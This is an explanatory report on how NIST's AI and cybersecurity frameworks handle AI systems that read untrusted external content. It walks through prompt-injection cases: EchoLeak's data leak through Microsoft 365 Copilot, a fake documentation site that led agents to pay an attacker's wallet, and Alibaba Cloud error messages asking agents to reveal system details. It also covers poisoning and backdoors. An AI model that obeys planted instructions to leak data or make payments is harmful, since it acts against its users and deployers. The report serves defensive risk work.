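# Risk management frameworks for securing AI systems that process untrusted external content

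## What can go wrong when an AI system reads content from outsiders?

Many AI systems now process material that their operators did not write. An e-mail assistant summarises whatever arrives in the inbox, and a coding tool looks up documentation on the open web. Untrusted external content is any text, image, file or tool output that an AI system processes and that someone outside the operator's control could have written or altered. Most of it is harmless, but some contains instructions that the AI system may carry out as if they came from its user.

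Organisations that want to use such systems have to decide how much of this danger they will accept, how to reduce the rest and who is responsible for the outcome. Risk management frameworks set out a procedure for making those decisions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a prominent one, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), for voluntary use in January 2023. It covers AI risks in general, so anyone who applies it to outside content first needs to know how the attack works.

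### One stream of text

A large language model, the kind of model behind most chatbots and AI assistants, takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The software adds that token to the sequence and the model predicts again, until the answer is complete. Anything meant to influence the answer must be in the sequence. So when a user asks an e-mail assistant to summarize the morning's e-mails, the software around the model assembles a single text, called the prompt. The prompt might start with the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's request and then the e-mails. The model receives all of it in the same form, as tokens.

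In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that developers make the mistake of trusting a model's answer as if a solid boundary separated their instructions from the outsider's text. For example, a recruiter might use an AI tool to score each CV against the job requirements, and a candidate might add hidden text telling the system to approve the CV for interview. The recruiter would regard that text as data, but it appears in the prompt as another instruction, and the model may follow it.

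Prompt injection resembles SQL injection but is harder to prevent. For almost thirty years attackers have typed fragments of SQL, the language in which programs query databases, into web forms, and badly built websites have run those fragments as commands. The remedy is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's input to the database separately so that the database engine cannot execute the input. This works because a database engine processes commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts tokens. A developer can label the outside text and instruct the model to treat it as data, which helps, but the labels are more text in the same stream and nothing guarantees that the model will follow the instruction. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have a remedy as complete as the one for SQL injection. Vassilev, Oprea and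 colleagues (2025) give the same diagnosis in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, writing that generative models "combine the data and instruction channels".

### Indirect prompt injection and its relatives

Indirect prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content an AI system will later read, so that the system follows the attacker instead of its user. The attacker doesn't need to use the system directly, only to control something it will read, such as a web page, a shared document or an e-mail that reaches the right inbox. Injected text can disable part of a service, for instance by telling the model not to use its search tool. It can also corrupt the output, so that a summary leaves out a source or recommends a fraudulent product, or make the system disclose private data.

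In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions that compete with the developer's, perhaps to make a customer service bot reveal its standing instructions. Jailbreaking means bypassing a model's restrictions on what it will produce, such as its refusal to help with something dangerous. Jailbreakers are usually users too, but an outsider can hide jailbreaking text in a web page, so the categories overlap. The right defence still depends on who is attacking. An operator can warn or ban a user who attacks the system, but when the attack arrives by e-mail, the user is often the victim, and checking their identity doesn't prevent the attack.

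Training data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker slips examples into the data a developer uses to train a model. The effect ends up in the model itself, for example as a trigger phrase that switches off its safeguards for anyone who types it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, poisoning a relatively small portion of the data can be enough. They also warn that a backdoor in a model from an outside supplier can survive when a company trains the model further for its own purposes. Indirect prompt injection, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged, and the operator can prevent the attack by deleting the malicious e-mail before the system reads it.

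Many companies connect a model to their own files through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document store for passages relevant to a question and copies them into the prompt. Someone who can add documents to the store can steer the answers to chosen questions, and researchers have done this with a single document. Vassilev and colleagues list this poisoning of the knowledge base as a technique of indirect prompt injection. That fits the mechanism, since the text takes effect only when the system reads it, but the case is less clear-cut because a planted document need not contain a command. A convincing false statement may be enough, and a filter that looks for commands would miss it.

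Planted instructions are already common enough on the web to find by searching. In April 2026, Google reported the results of a search for known injection patterns. It searched a repository that collects 2–3 billion crawled pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. SecurityWeek reported that the findings included pranks, search engine optimisation, attempts to keep AI agents away, and some malicious attacks. A search for known patterns mostly catches people who use familiar wording, so we can learn little from it about careful attackers.

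Outside content also includes the output of tools, even those from a well-known supplier. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer whose routine queries to the Chinese cloud provider began to return errors in December 2026. The errors contained a long English text with instructions for the AI agent running the queries to send back the computer's login name, its public IP address and the agent's own instructions. The developer checked the connection and found a valid certificate for the provider's domain. Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text, called it a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop. There is no sign that any agent complied, but checking the source of the response would not have blocked the text, because it did come from the supplier.

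### Why agents raise the stakes

An AI agent is a system in which a model uses tools to take actions such as searching, sending e-mail or running code. The software gives the model a task, executes the action that the model selects, adds the result to the prompt and asks for the next action. Each round carries out an action and can bring more outside text into the prompt.

A successful injection makes a plain summariser produce a bad summary, which a person may notice. It can make an agent send a file or a payment. David C suggests estimating the damage by assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. An agent that can send e-mail could even spread the attack by mailing the malicious message to everyone in the user's contact list, whose own agents would then read it.

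Attackers have hidden instructions in web pages to try to make AI agents send them money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a website, found by the security company Zscaler, that posed as the documentation of a programming library. In hidden text on the page, the attacker told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and gave directions for paying the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler tested its own agent on the site in a sandbox with 26 different models, and the agent made the payment with four of them. In a second test, on a site that impersonated a cryptocurrency service, two models rated the fake as legitimate when they had no trusted reference to the real site, but none did when the real site was available for comparison.

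The result of four out of 26 offers limited reassurance because it comes from one rather crude trap, and an attacker who sees the trap fail can rewrite the page. Researchers who set out to break agents have had little trouble. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and the memory that an agent keeps.

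### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a widely used product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant in Microsoft's office software that can read the e-mails and files its user can access. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found the flaw and reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. It began with an e-mail from outside the company that carried no malware and read like ordinary business correspondence, but contained instructions for Copilot. The employee who received it did not have to open it or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot's search would pull the e-mail into the prompt along with internal documents. The model would then follow the planted instructions and put sensitive details from those documents into a web address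 in its answer. The employee's software would load that address automatically, as it would load a picture, sending the details to the attacker's server. Anything in Copilot's prompt at that moment could leak.

Microsoft had protected the product with a classifier that screened incoming text for injection attempts, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a list of approved domains that limited what the software could load. Aim Labs found a way past all three. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, but they had no public warning during the months when the flaw was open. The flaw became public on 11 June, and *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry at Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists its severity score as 9.3, in the "critical" range. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against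 a real target.

Aim Labs showed that EchoLeak worked, but no theft is on record, which should temper Reddy and Gujral's description of it as the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. The design error was not new. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that about a dozen earlier products had leaked data in the same pattern, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way for data to leave. EchoLeak differed in that the victim did not have to click anything.

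Reddy and Gujral mention that, as part of the repair, Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from incoming content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. With the second measure, Copilot may miss an e-mail that the user needed. Neither measure changes how the model processes text. In 2026 Microsoft disclosed another command-injection flaw in the same product, *CVE-2026-42824*, which also allowed an unauthorised attacker to disclose information over a network. Microsoft again fixed the flaw on its own side.

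### Risk, and four kinds of document

Risk combines the likelihood of a harmful event with the severity of its consequences. Suppose a planted instruction succeeds once in a hundred attempts against two systems that use the same model. One system writes summaries, and a spoiled summary costs $50 to fix. The other pays invoices, and a false payment costs $50,000. The expected loss per attempt is 50 cents for the first system and $500 for the second. The losses differ because of what the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, allowed each system to do. In practice, the gap in total losses is probably even wider, because attackers pick their targets and will make more attempts against a system that can pay invoices.

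An organisation can therefore reduce the likelihood, the consequences or both. The risk that remains is the residual risk. David C advises that if a system's security cannot tolerate it, the job may not be a good use for a language model. Vassilev and colleagues do not say how much residual risk is tolerable, because they consider that too dependent on the application.

Four kinds of document affect these decisions, and people often confuse them. A risk management framework, such as the AI RMF, describes a process, including who decides, what they examine and how they follow it up. A control catalogue lists specific technical or organisational safeguards that an organisation can put in place and check. NIST's main catalogue is Special Publication 800-53, which gives every control a code. An attack taxonomy names and sorts attackers' methods, so that two engineers who say "indirect prompt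 injection" mean the same thing. A law creates duties that a court or a public authority can enforce. NIST's attack taxonomy, by contrast, states that it is voluntary and lacks the force of law.

EchoLeak shows how the four fit together. The taxonomy supplies the name of the attack. Reddy and Gujral matched the steps of the attack to controls in the catalogue, such as AC-6, which limits a system's access to what it needs, and AC-4, which restricts where information may flow. A company that followed a framework would have made someone responsible for asking, before the rollout, whether Copilot should read strangers' e-mail alongside confidential files. If data had leaked, the law would have determined what the company owed the people affected.

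US documents since autumn 2026 use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" because Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, tells federal agencies to use those terms for whatever US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Older documents keep their wording, so the AI RMF has kept its name, but NIST's project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* had "Securing AI Systems" in its title until 20 October 2026. SP 800-53 already used "SI" for its "System and Information Integrity" family of controls, so the letters in a code such as SI-10 (the validation of information that enters a system) do not refer to super intelligence.

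## What does NIST's AI Risk Management Framework ask organisations to do?

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a guide for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI systems, in any sector. It divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation decides who is responsible for AI risk and what rules they follow. Under Map, it works out what a particular system is for and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests the system, and under Manage, it decides what to do about the results. The functions contain 19 categories, which contain 72 subcategories. Measure 2.7, for example, is the seventh subcategory in the second category of Measure.

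The subcategories describe outcomes. Under Measure 2.7, for example, the organisation has evaluated the system's security and resilience and documented the results. NIST doesn't specify which tests to run or what score is good enough, and writes that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". Organisations can apply all the subcategories or select some. Once they have a governance structure, they can carry out the functions in any order, though NIST expects most organisations to start with Map and to repeat the process as the system changes.

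NIST also lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. A law firm might forbid its AI assistant from ever reading outside e-mail together with client files, while an online shop might allow the same combination, and both could be following the framework. NIST does set limits, such as advising organisations to safely stop developing and using a system where severe harm is already occurring, until they can control the risks. Otherwise, a company that follows the framework will have made a deliberate decision about outside content, though it may still be a bad decision.

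NIST also publishes the AI RMF Playbook, an online companion that suggests concrete actions for achieving the outcomes. The Playbook is voluntary too, and organisations can use whichever suggestions suit them.

### Govern and Map

Govern applies to the whole organisation. NIST calls it "cross-cutting" because it enables the other three functions. For example, a test result is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on it. Govern's outcomes include an inventory of AI systems (Govern 1.6), clear roles and lines of communication (2.1), executives who take responsibility for decisions about AI risk (2.3), and practices that enable "AI testing, identification of incidents, and information sharing" (4.3). For an assistant that reads e-mail, this would mean that a particular person decides whether it may read mail from outside the company, and that employees know whom to tell if it behaves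 oddly.

Govern 6 covers "third-party software and data and other supply chain issues". Under Govern 6.1, the organisation has policies for the "AI risks associated with third-party entities", including the risk of infringing their intellectual property. Under Govern 6.2, it has contingency processes for when high-risk "third-party data or AI systems" fail or cause an incident. For example, a company buying a model would check the supplier before signing and plan for the model failing.

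The Map function covers a single AI system and its context. The organisation documents the system's intended purpose, its users, the relevant laws and the assumptions behind the design (Map 1.1). It also documents the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will oversee its output (Map 2.2). It should then know enough to make an initial decision about whether to go ahead. NIST warns that the people in charge of one part of a system often can't see or control the other parts, and that a deployer may overlook risks in its own use that the developer didn't have in mind. With outside content, for example, the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know that a customer will connect it to an inbox, and the customer may assume that the developer has already dealt with malicious text.

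Map 4 extends the analysis to "all components of the AI system including third-party software and data", and under Map 4.2 the organisation identifies and documents its internal controls for those components. Under Map 5.1, it estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, and NIST lists "public incident reports" among the evidence to use. For assistants similar to Microsoft 365 Copilot, relevant reports include the published accounts of EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that let an outsider extract company data by sending an e-mail.

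### Measure and Manage

Under Measure, the organisation selects metrics for the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant, and documents the risks it will not or cannot measure (Measure 1.1). It tests the system before deployment and regularly afterwards, with help from people who did not build it (Measure 1.3).

Measure 2.7 is the subcategory on security and resilience. NIST calls a system secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. NIST lists three common security concerns, which are adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err), data poisoning, and the theft of models, training data or other intellectual property. Prompt injection isn't on the list, which is unsurprising, since NIST published the framework less than two months after the release of ChatGPT. But the description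 of resilience is broad enough to include it. Resilience "goes beyond the provenance of the data to encompass unexpected or adversarial use", so an organisation can't satisfy Measure 2.7 just by showing that its data came from a reputable source.

The organisation also monitors the behaviour of the system and its components in production (Measure 2.4) and tracks "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks" over time (Measure 3.1). Both matter a lot for systems that process outside content, because the first malicious e-mail may arrive a year after testing ends.

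Under Manage, an organisation first decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether the project should proceed (Manage 1.1). It can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each high-priority risk. A company worried about its e-mail assistant could restrict what the assistant is able to send, buy insurance against part of the loss, keep outside mail away from the assistant, or accept the risk. It would then document the residual risk for the people who buy or use the system (1.4). Under Manage 2.1, it also considers alternatives that don't use AI, such as an ordinary inbox search, which can't follow instructions in an e-mail and may be good enough for some jobs.

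Other parts of Manage cover what happens after something goes wrong. The organisation should have procedures for responding to "a previously unknown risk" (Manage 2.3). It should assign responsibility for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use (2.4). An assistant that obeys an attacker meets that description. The organisation should also have plans for monitoring, incident response and recovery after deployment (4.1), and should inform the people affected (4.3). For suppliers, it should regularly monitor and control the risks from "third-party resources" (3.1) and monitor the pre-trained models it builds on (3.2).

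Organisations seem some way from achieving the framework's outcomes on incidents. In May 2026, more than 400 people from government, industry and academia attended a NIST workshop on the subject. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on what they told the agency, including gaps in preparedness and response. The areas for future work include evidence collection, information sharing, and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users, which were still unclear more than three years after NIST made clear responsibilities an outcome of the framework.

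### The Generative AI Profile

A profile is a version of the framework for a particular technology, sector or use. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as the Generative AI Profile or NIST AI 600-1, covers models that produce text, images and other content. It appeared in July 2024 and describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
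- confabulation, meaning false statements that a system presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenization
- human-AI configuration, which includes relying too much on a system
- information integrity, which includes disinformation
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
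- value chain and component integration

NIST places indirect prompt injection under information security and describes it as a remote attack on applications that use a language model, carried out by "injecting prompts into data likely to be retrieved". This matches EchoLeak, in which Copilot's search pulled the attacker's e-mail into the prompt. NIST also noted that security researchers had already used such injections to steal proprietary data and run malicious code on other people's machines. The Profile containing these warnings came out almost a year before the public learned of EchoLeak.

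NIST lists third-party risks separately, under "value chain and component integration". This entry covers upstream components, such as datasets, pre-trained models and software libraries, that enter a system without being traceable, as well as "improper supplier vetting across the AI lifecycle". NIST adds that when a system has many third-party components, it may be hard to attribute a fault to any one of them.

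The Profile suggests actions for many of the framework's subcategories. The second action for Manage 3.1, MG-3.1-002, is to test for value chain risks such as data poisoning and malware. MG-3.1-003 is to reassess the model's risks after fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose) or adding RAG. MS-2.7-007 is to red-team the system (deliberately try to make it fail) using attacks that include prompt injection.

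MS-2.7-007 is the only suggested action in which NIST names prompt injection, and it doesn't distinguish direct from indirect injection. A red team could therefore report that it had carried out the action after typing hostile prompts into the chat window, without testing any planted in documents.

The Profile contains dozens of suggestions about tracing what an AI system produces or was trained on, but only a few about the text it reads while running. This is partly because NIST drew on a public working group whose remit covered only governance, content provenance, testing before deployment, and the disclosure of incidents, and most of the suggested actions address those four subjects. Content provenance means the origin and history of a piece of content, but in the Profile it usually refers to material that AI systems generate, which developers might watermark so that others can recognise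 it.

### Suppliers and strangers

A company that buys a language model and connects it to its employees' inboxes can investigate the model's supplier before signing anything. NIST suggests carrying out a supplier risk assessment (GV-6.1-005), putting security requirements in the contract (GV-6.1-004), looking the supplier up in databases of incidents and vulnerabilities (GV-6.1-009), settling who is liable for incidents (GV-6.2-007) and reviewing the model's documentation (MG-3.1-005). These steps work because the company knows who the supplier is, can refuse to buy, and can hold the supplier to a contract afterwards.

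The company can't do any of this with the sender of an unexpected e-mail, who may be anonymous or impersonating someone else and has promised the company nothing. The text didn't exist when the company approved the system, and the assistant may read it seconds after it arrives. A company with 30 AI suppliers could review each of them once a year, but if its 1,000 employees each receive 20 e-mails a day from outside, the assistant has access to 20,000 new, unvetted texts a day, not counting web pages.

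The definitions in the AI RMF fit suppliers much better than strangers whose content reaches an AI system. NIST defines third-party entities as "providers, developers, vendors, and evaluators of data, algorithms, models, and/or systems" for another organisation, and places them outside the team of "the organization that acquires its technologies or services". Someone who sends a company an unsolicited e-mail hasn't provided anything the company set out to acquire. NIST treats "Data and Input" as one dimension of an AI system, but the tasks it assigns to designers there, such as gathering and cleaning data and documenting the dataset, suit a dataset assembled in advance.

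Some of the suggested actions make no sense for external content. For example, in MP-5.2-002, NIST recommends "regular engagements with AI Actors responsible for inputs to GAI [generative AI] systems". An organisation can meet with a vendor that supplies a dataset, but not with an attacker who sends a malicious e-mail.

Vetting the services that deliver outside text, such as a mail provider or search tool, is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the text is safe. A sound search tool will return a malicious page if the page matches the query. In the EchoLeak case, Microsoft would very likely have passed a careful customer's vetting, but the dangerous text came from someone else.

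Supplier vetting is still one of the few defences a buyer has against a poisoned model. It also means customers know whom to complain to, as they did when Alibaba Cloud put instructions for AI agents into its error messages. But they could complain only after their agents had received the text, so a company also needs some protection when its agents read content from a known supplier.

### How far the wording stretches

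We can read parts of the AI RMF more broadly. Govern 6.2 refers to incidents in "third-party data" and Manage 3.1 to "third-party resources", and neither term obviously implies a contract with the third party. Govern 6.1 and the heading of Manage 3 do refer to third-party "entities", but an e-mail from a stranger is third-party data in the ordinary sense. On this reading, the company needs a contingency process for malicious mail and needs to monitor and control outside text while the system is running, and it can do both without knowing who wrote the text.

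An appendix to the Profile gives some support to this reading, as NIST mentions a need for clear guidelines on "the collection and use of third-party data for model inputs". However, the measures that follow are all ways of dealing with suppliers: procurement checks, service level agreements, auditors' reports, and software bills of materials (lists of the components in a piece of software).

Map 4 takes more effort. The connection to an inbox is a component of an AI system, although an e-mail isn't one in any normal sense. A team that maps this connection and asks what could come through it will find the injection risk. But the team could also say it has mapped the component after recording only the connector's name, vendor and licence terms, without learning anything about injection.

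The parts of the framework that don't mention third parties probably cover untrusted content best. Map 5.1 (likelihood and magnitude), Measure 2.4 (monitoring in production), Measure 2.7 (security and resilience) and Manage 2.4 (deactivation) all concern the system's behaviour and its effects, so they apply regardless of who wrote the text or whether anyone could have vetted the author. An organisation worried about outside content would do well to start with these four and handle the supplier provisions separately.

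The Profile's most helpful actions are also not where a security team would look for them. Under MP-2.1-002, an organisation tests the "data and content flows within the GAI system", including the original sources. If it traces outside text from entry to everything the text can influence, it has done much of the necessary analysis. Under MP-2.2-002, it observes how the system interacts with external networks. The re-assessment after adding RAG (MG-3.1-003) is well timed, because that is often when outsiders' text first enters the prompt. MG-3.1-001 includes filtering inputs and outputs.

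NIST tagged every suggested action with the risks it addresses, and none of these four has the information security tag. MP-2.1-002 has the tags for intellectual property and data privacy, and MP-2.2-002 has the tag for information integrity. The other two have the value chain tag, and one of them also has the intellectual property tag. A security engineer who searched the Profile for "Information Security" would find the red-teaming action but miss these four.

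In MG-3.1-001, NIST lists RAG among the controls that an organisation can apply to third-party resources, alongside filtering and background checks. In MG-3.1-003, it treats RAG as a reason to reassess the risks. Both are correct, because retrieval can reduce false statements by giving the model real documents to work from, but it also gives an attacker a way into the system. NIST doesn't spell out the risk of attack there, and a reader who saw only the first action might add RAG as a safeguard without reassessing the risks.

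Under GV-1.6-002, an organisation defines exemptions from its AI inventory for generative AI that is part of other application software. Without them, the inventory might have to include every word processor with a writing aid. But a broad exemption would also exclude the kind of assistant that EchoLeak affected, since Copilot is part of Microsoft's office software. A company is unlikely to map, test or monitor a system that isn't in its inventory.

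The framework is deliberately general. Its term "security and resilience" can cover attacks that nobody had thought of in January 2023, while a list of known attacks would have become outdated. NIST also acknowledged that the guidance available before the AI RMF could not "confront the challenging risks related to generative AI" or account for "the complex attack surface of AI systems". Nothing in the wording prevents a company from using the framework to deal with indirect prompt injection.

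I think this defence shows that the AI RMF does not exclude the problem, but an organisation could still easily follow the framework and miss it.

Each of the generous readings above depends on already knowing about the attack. A compliance officer who knows about supply chains but has never heard of prompt injection, and who works from the category headings, will probably write a good supplier questionnaire and leave the inbox unprotected.

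### The revision and the critical infrastructure profile

A new version could close this gap. NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* carries the notice "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised", with no completion date. No public draft had appeared by early December 2026, so version 1.0 is still the current version.

GovCIO Media's *NIST Explains What's Next for Federal AI Standards* reports that the Trump administration called for the revision in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, so security doesn't seem to be the reason for the revision. In the AI RMF, this suggests changes to Govern 3, on workforce diversity, and perhaps to Measure 2.12, on environmental impact. Neither concerns outside content, and a revision limited to these changes would leave Govern 6, Map 4 and Manage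 3 as they are. If NIST made similar cuts to the Profile, the information integrity actions, including MP-2.2-002 on external networks, might be at risk.

The security company NordLayer writes that the next version will be AI RMF 1.1 and that NIST will update the Playbook afterwards. NIST's page doesn't confirm the version number. If it is right, the changes will probably be modest, because NIST changes the first digit only for major revisions. NIST also expects to hold a formal review, with input from the AI community, no later than 2028.

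The critical infrastructure profile is at an even earlier stage. On 7 April 2026 NIST released a concept note for it, an outline that comes before a draft. The profile will point operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, towards specific practices to consider when they use AI. A planted instruction could do physical damage in these systems, so the profile would be a natural place to address run-time content explicitly. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last modified on 30 September 2026, still listed the profile as a concept note.

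NIST is addressing attacks of this kind more specifically outside the AI RMF. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft of a new *Adversarial Machine Learning* taxonomy that focuses on attacks on agents and how to mitigate them (NIST, 2026), and it is accepting comments until 18 December. NIST is also preparing control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI systems.

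## How do NIST's cybersecurity documents turn this into controls?

Organisations that follow the AI RMF evaluate the security of their AI systems and document the results, but two companies could use such different tests that an auditor would struggle to tell which system was safer. NIST's cybersecurity documents come closer to specifying safeguards that someone can inspect. The Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) divides security into more specific outcomes, a draft profile relates those outcomes to AI, and the SP 800-53 catalogue supplies the controls.

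Suppose a company has an agent that researches suppliers on the web. Under PR.AA-05, one of the CSF's outcomes, the company gives users and services only the access they need. AC-6, least privilege, is a matching control in the catalogue. To apply it, the company has to decide what access the agent needs. It might decide that the agent should be able to read the folder of supplier contracts but not change it. An auditor can then check this by trying to edit a contract from the agent's account.

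NIST has finished the CSF and the catalogue, but its AI versions of them are still drafts or plans. So for now, a company mostly has to work out for itself what a control means for an agent.

### The Cybersecurity Framework

NIST published CSF 2.0 in February 2024 as voluntary guidance for managing cybersecurity risk. It has 106 subcategories under six functions, which overlap with the four functions of the AI RMF. The match is only rough:

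| CSF 2.0 function | What the organisation does | Closest part of the AI RMF | Example for an agent that reads web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets strategy, policy and responsibilities for cybersecurity risk | Govern | Name the person who decides where the agent may browse |
| Identify | Works out what it has and what threatens it | Map, and the testing in Measure | List the agent's tools and the data it can reach |
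| Protect | Puts safeguards in place | Manage | Remove permissions the agent doesn't need |
| Detect | Finds and analyses possible attacks | Measure 2.4 (monitoring in production) | Look for requests to unfamiliar addresses |
| Respond | Acts on an incident | Manage 2.3, 2.4 and 4.1 | Suspend the agent's account |
| Recover | Restores what the incident damaged | Manage 4.1 | Undo the agent's changes to files |

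The CSF covers safeguards in much more detail than the AI RMF. Its Protect function alone has 22 subcategories, on subjects such as access, training, backups and software installation, whereas the AI RMF lists mitigation as one of several ways to treat a risk under Manage. But the CSF has no close equivalent of Manage 1.1, under which an organisation decides whether an AI project should go ahead, and it leaves out harms unrelated to security, such as biased output. A company can use both, and NIST refers readers of the AI RMF to the CSF for help with cybersecurity.

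### The draft Cyber AI Profile

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through the CSF's subcategories and notes what changes when AI is involved. Its three focus areas are protecting an organisation's own AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for cyber defence ("Defend") and resisting attackers who use AI ("Thwart"). An instruction planted on a web page belongs mainly under Secure, since the organisation's own AI system is the target.

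Each subcategory has a proposed priority for each focus area: 1 for high, 2 for moderate and 3 for "foundational", which doesn't mean low. PR.AA-05, on access permissions, has priority 1 under Secure. Its notes recommend giving AI agents only the permissions their role requires, and suggest that AI systems may need their own access policies because they can interact in unpredictable ways. For many other subcategories, the notes say only that standard cybersecurity practices apply, so a security team can carry on as before.

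Megas and colleagues call the ranking "a subjective exercise" that draws on observations in the field and expert judgement. A priority of 1 is therefore an informed opinion about urgency, not a measurement of how many attacks the safeguard would stop.

The draft deals with outside content more directly than the AI RMF. Under GV.SC-01, on supply chain risk, Megas and colleagues write that "all data input (both training and inference input)" is part of the AI supply chain. Inference input is whatever a model receives while running, so it includes a stranger's e-mail or a web page. In principle, this closes the gap the AI RMF leaves between suppliers and strangers.

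GV.SC-01 doesn't help much in practice, because other supply chain outcomes, such as security requirements in contracts (GV.SC-05) and due diligence before a formal relationship (GV.SC-06), assume there is a supplier. A company that takes GV.SC-01 literally would have to add every page its agent visits to its supply chain, but could apply few supply chain measures to those pages.

Other entries are more practical. Under ID.RA-01, the organisation records adversarial input as a new class of vulnerability, and under ID.RA-03 it considers that someone might manipulate an AI system into running code. Under DE.CM-09, it may monitor the inputs and outputs of its AI systems. All three have priority 1 under Secure, while GV.SC-01 has priority 2, so a company working in priority order would reach the useful measures first. Under PR.PS-05, which also has priority 2, Megas and colleagues recommend that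 most applications restrict an agent's ability to run arbitrary code, confine it to a sandbox, require approval for it, or remove it.

They also point out a problem with recovery. After an ordinary software failure, a company can often go back to an earlier version. But if a model is susceptible to hostile input, its earlier versions may be too, and building a resistant one may take a lot of work. For example, restoring last month's model would do little against prompt injection if that model also followed planted instructions.

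The draft is explicitly unfinished. NIST accepted comments until 30 January 2026 and held a workshop that month. According to Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026), in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, participants discussed AI attack surfaces, the need for a consistent taxonomy, and ideas for more specific guidance, such as use cases. NIST planned to release a fuller version, the initial public draft, during 2026. It doesn't seem to have appeared by early December, so the December 2025 text appears to be the latest version.

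### The control catalogue and its AI overlays

The 20 families of controls in SP 800-53 apply to information systems of every kind. NIST left blanks in many of the controls for the organisation to fill in. Under AC-4, for instance, the organisation has to write its own rules about where information may flow and then enforce them.

The draft Profile lists control codes beside each subcategory, but Megas and colleagues copied them unchanged from an existing mapping between the CSF and SP 800-53, so the codes don't always fit the Profile's notes. For example, the note about monitoring for adversarial inputs is under DE.CM-09, but SI-10, the control for checking inputs, is listed under PR.DS-10, on protecting data in use. A security engineer who followed only the codes for DE.CM-09 would miss SI-10.

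NIST intends to adapt the controls through control overlays. An overlay is a selection of controls for one kind of system, and NIST explains that it can also modify the controls, add guidance and set any values the controls leave open. An overlay for web-browsing agents could, for example, use AC-4 to bar an agent from contacting an unapproved address after opening a confidential file. Organisations can choose whether to use an overlay and how much of it to adopt.

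NIST (2025) proposed five use cases in an August concept paper: generative AI such as an assistant built on a language model, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and the work of AI developers. The project has moved slowly. NIST aimed to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for predictive AI, a step short of a public draft. In October 2026 the project page, which now uses the name COSIS instead of COSAiS, still listed no draft of either agent overlay.

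Predictive AI, such as a fraud detector, classifies things or makes forecasts. An attacker can feed such a system misleading data, but it usually can't carry out instructions written in that data. NIST has therefore made the most visible progress on a use case where indirect prompt injection matters little.

### Three controls and an agent that reads the web

The company with the supplier research agent, which reads web pages and supplier contracts and compares prices, has to interpret the general catalogue until the agent overlays exist.

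Under information flow enforcement (AC-4), the company could block the agent from connecting to addresses outside an approved list. The software around the model can enforce this regardless of the model's output, so an attacker can't bypass the block by manipulating the model.

But even "read-only" web access lets an agent send data out. To fetch a page, the agent sends an address to someone's server, and a hijacked agent can write confidential prices into that address. EchoLeak got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot in much the same way. A short list of approved sites makes this harder, but an agent limited to 20 sites isn't much use for finding new suppliers.

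Flow rules also often depend on labels, such as "confidential" on a file. When a contract and a web page enter the same prompt, the model's answer may draw on both, and nothing in the answer reliably shows which words came from which source. Megas and colleagues similarly note that an operator can tightly control what an ordinary SQL query returns from a database, but that this is harder when an AI system searches by meaning. The company could safely treat everything the agent writes as confidential once it has opened a contract, but then the agent could no longer send a supplier a simple question about delivery dates.

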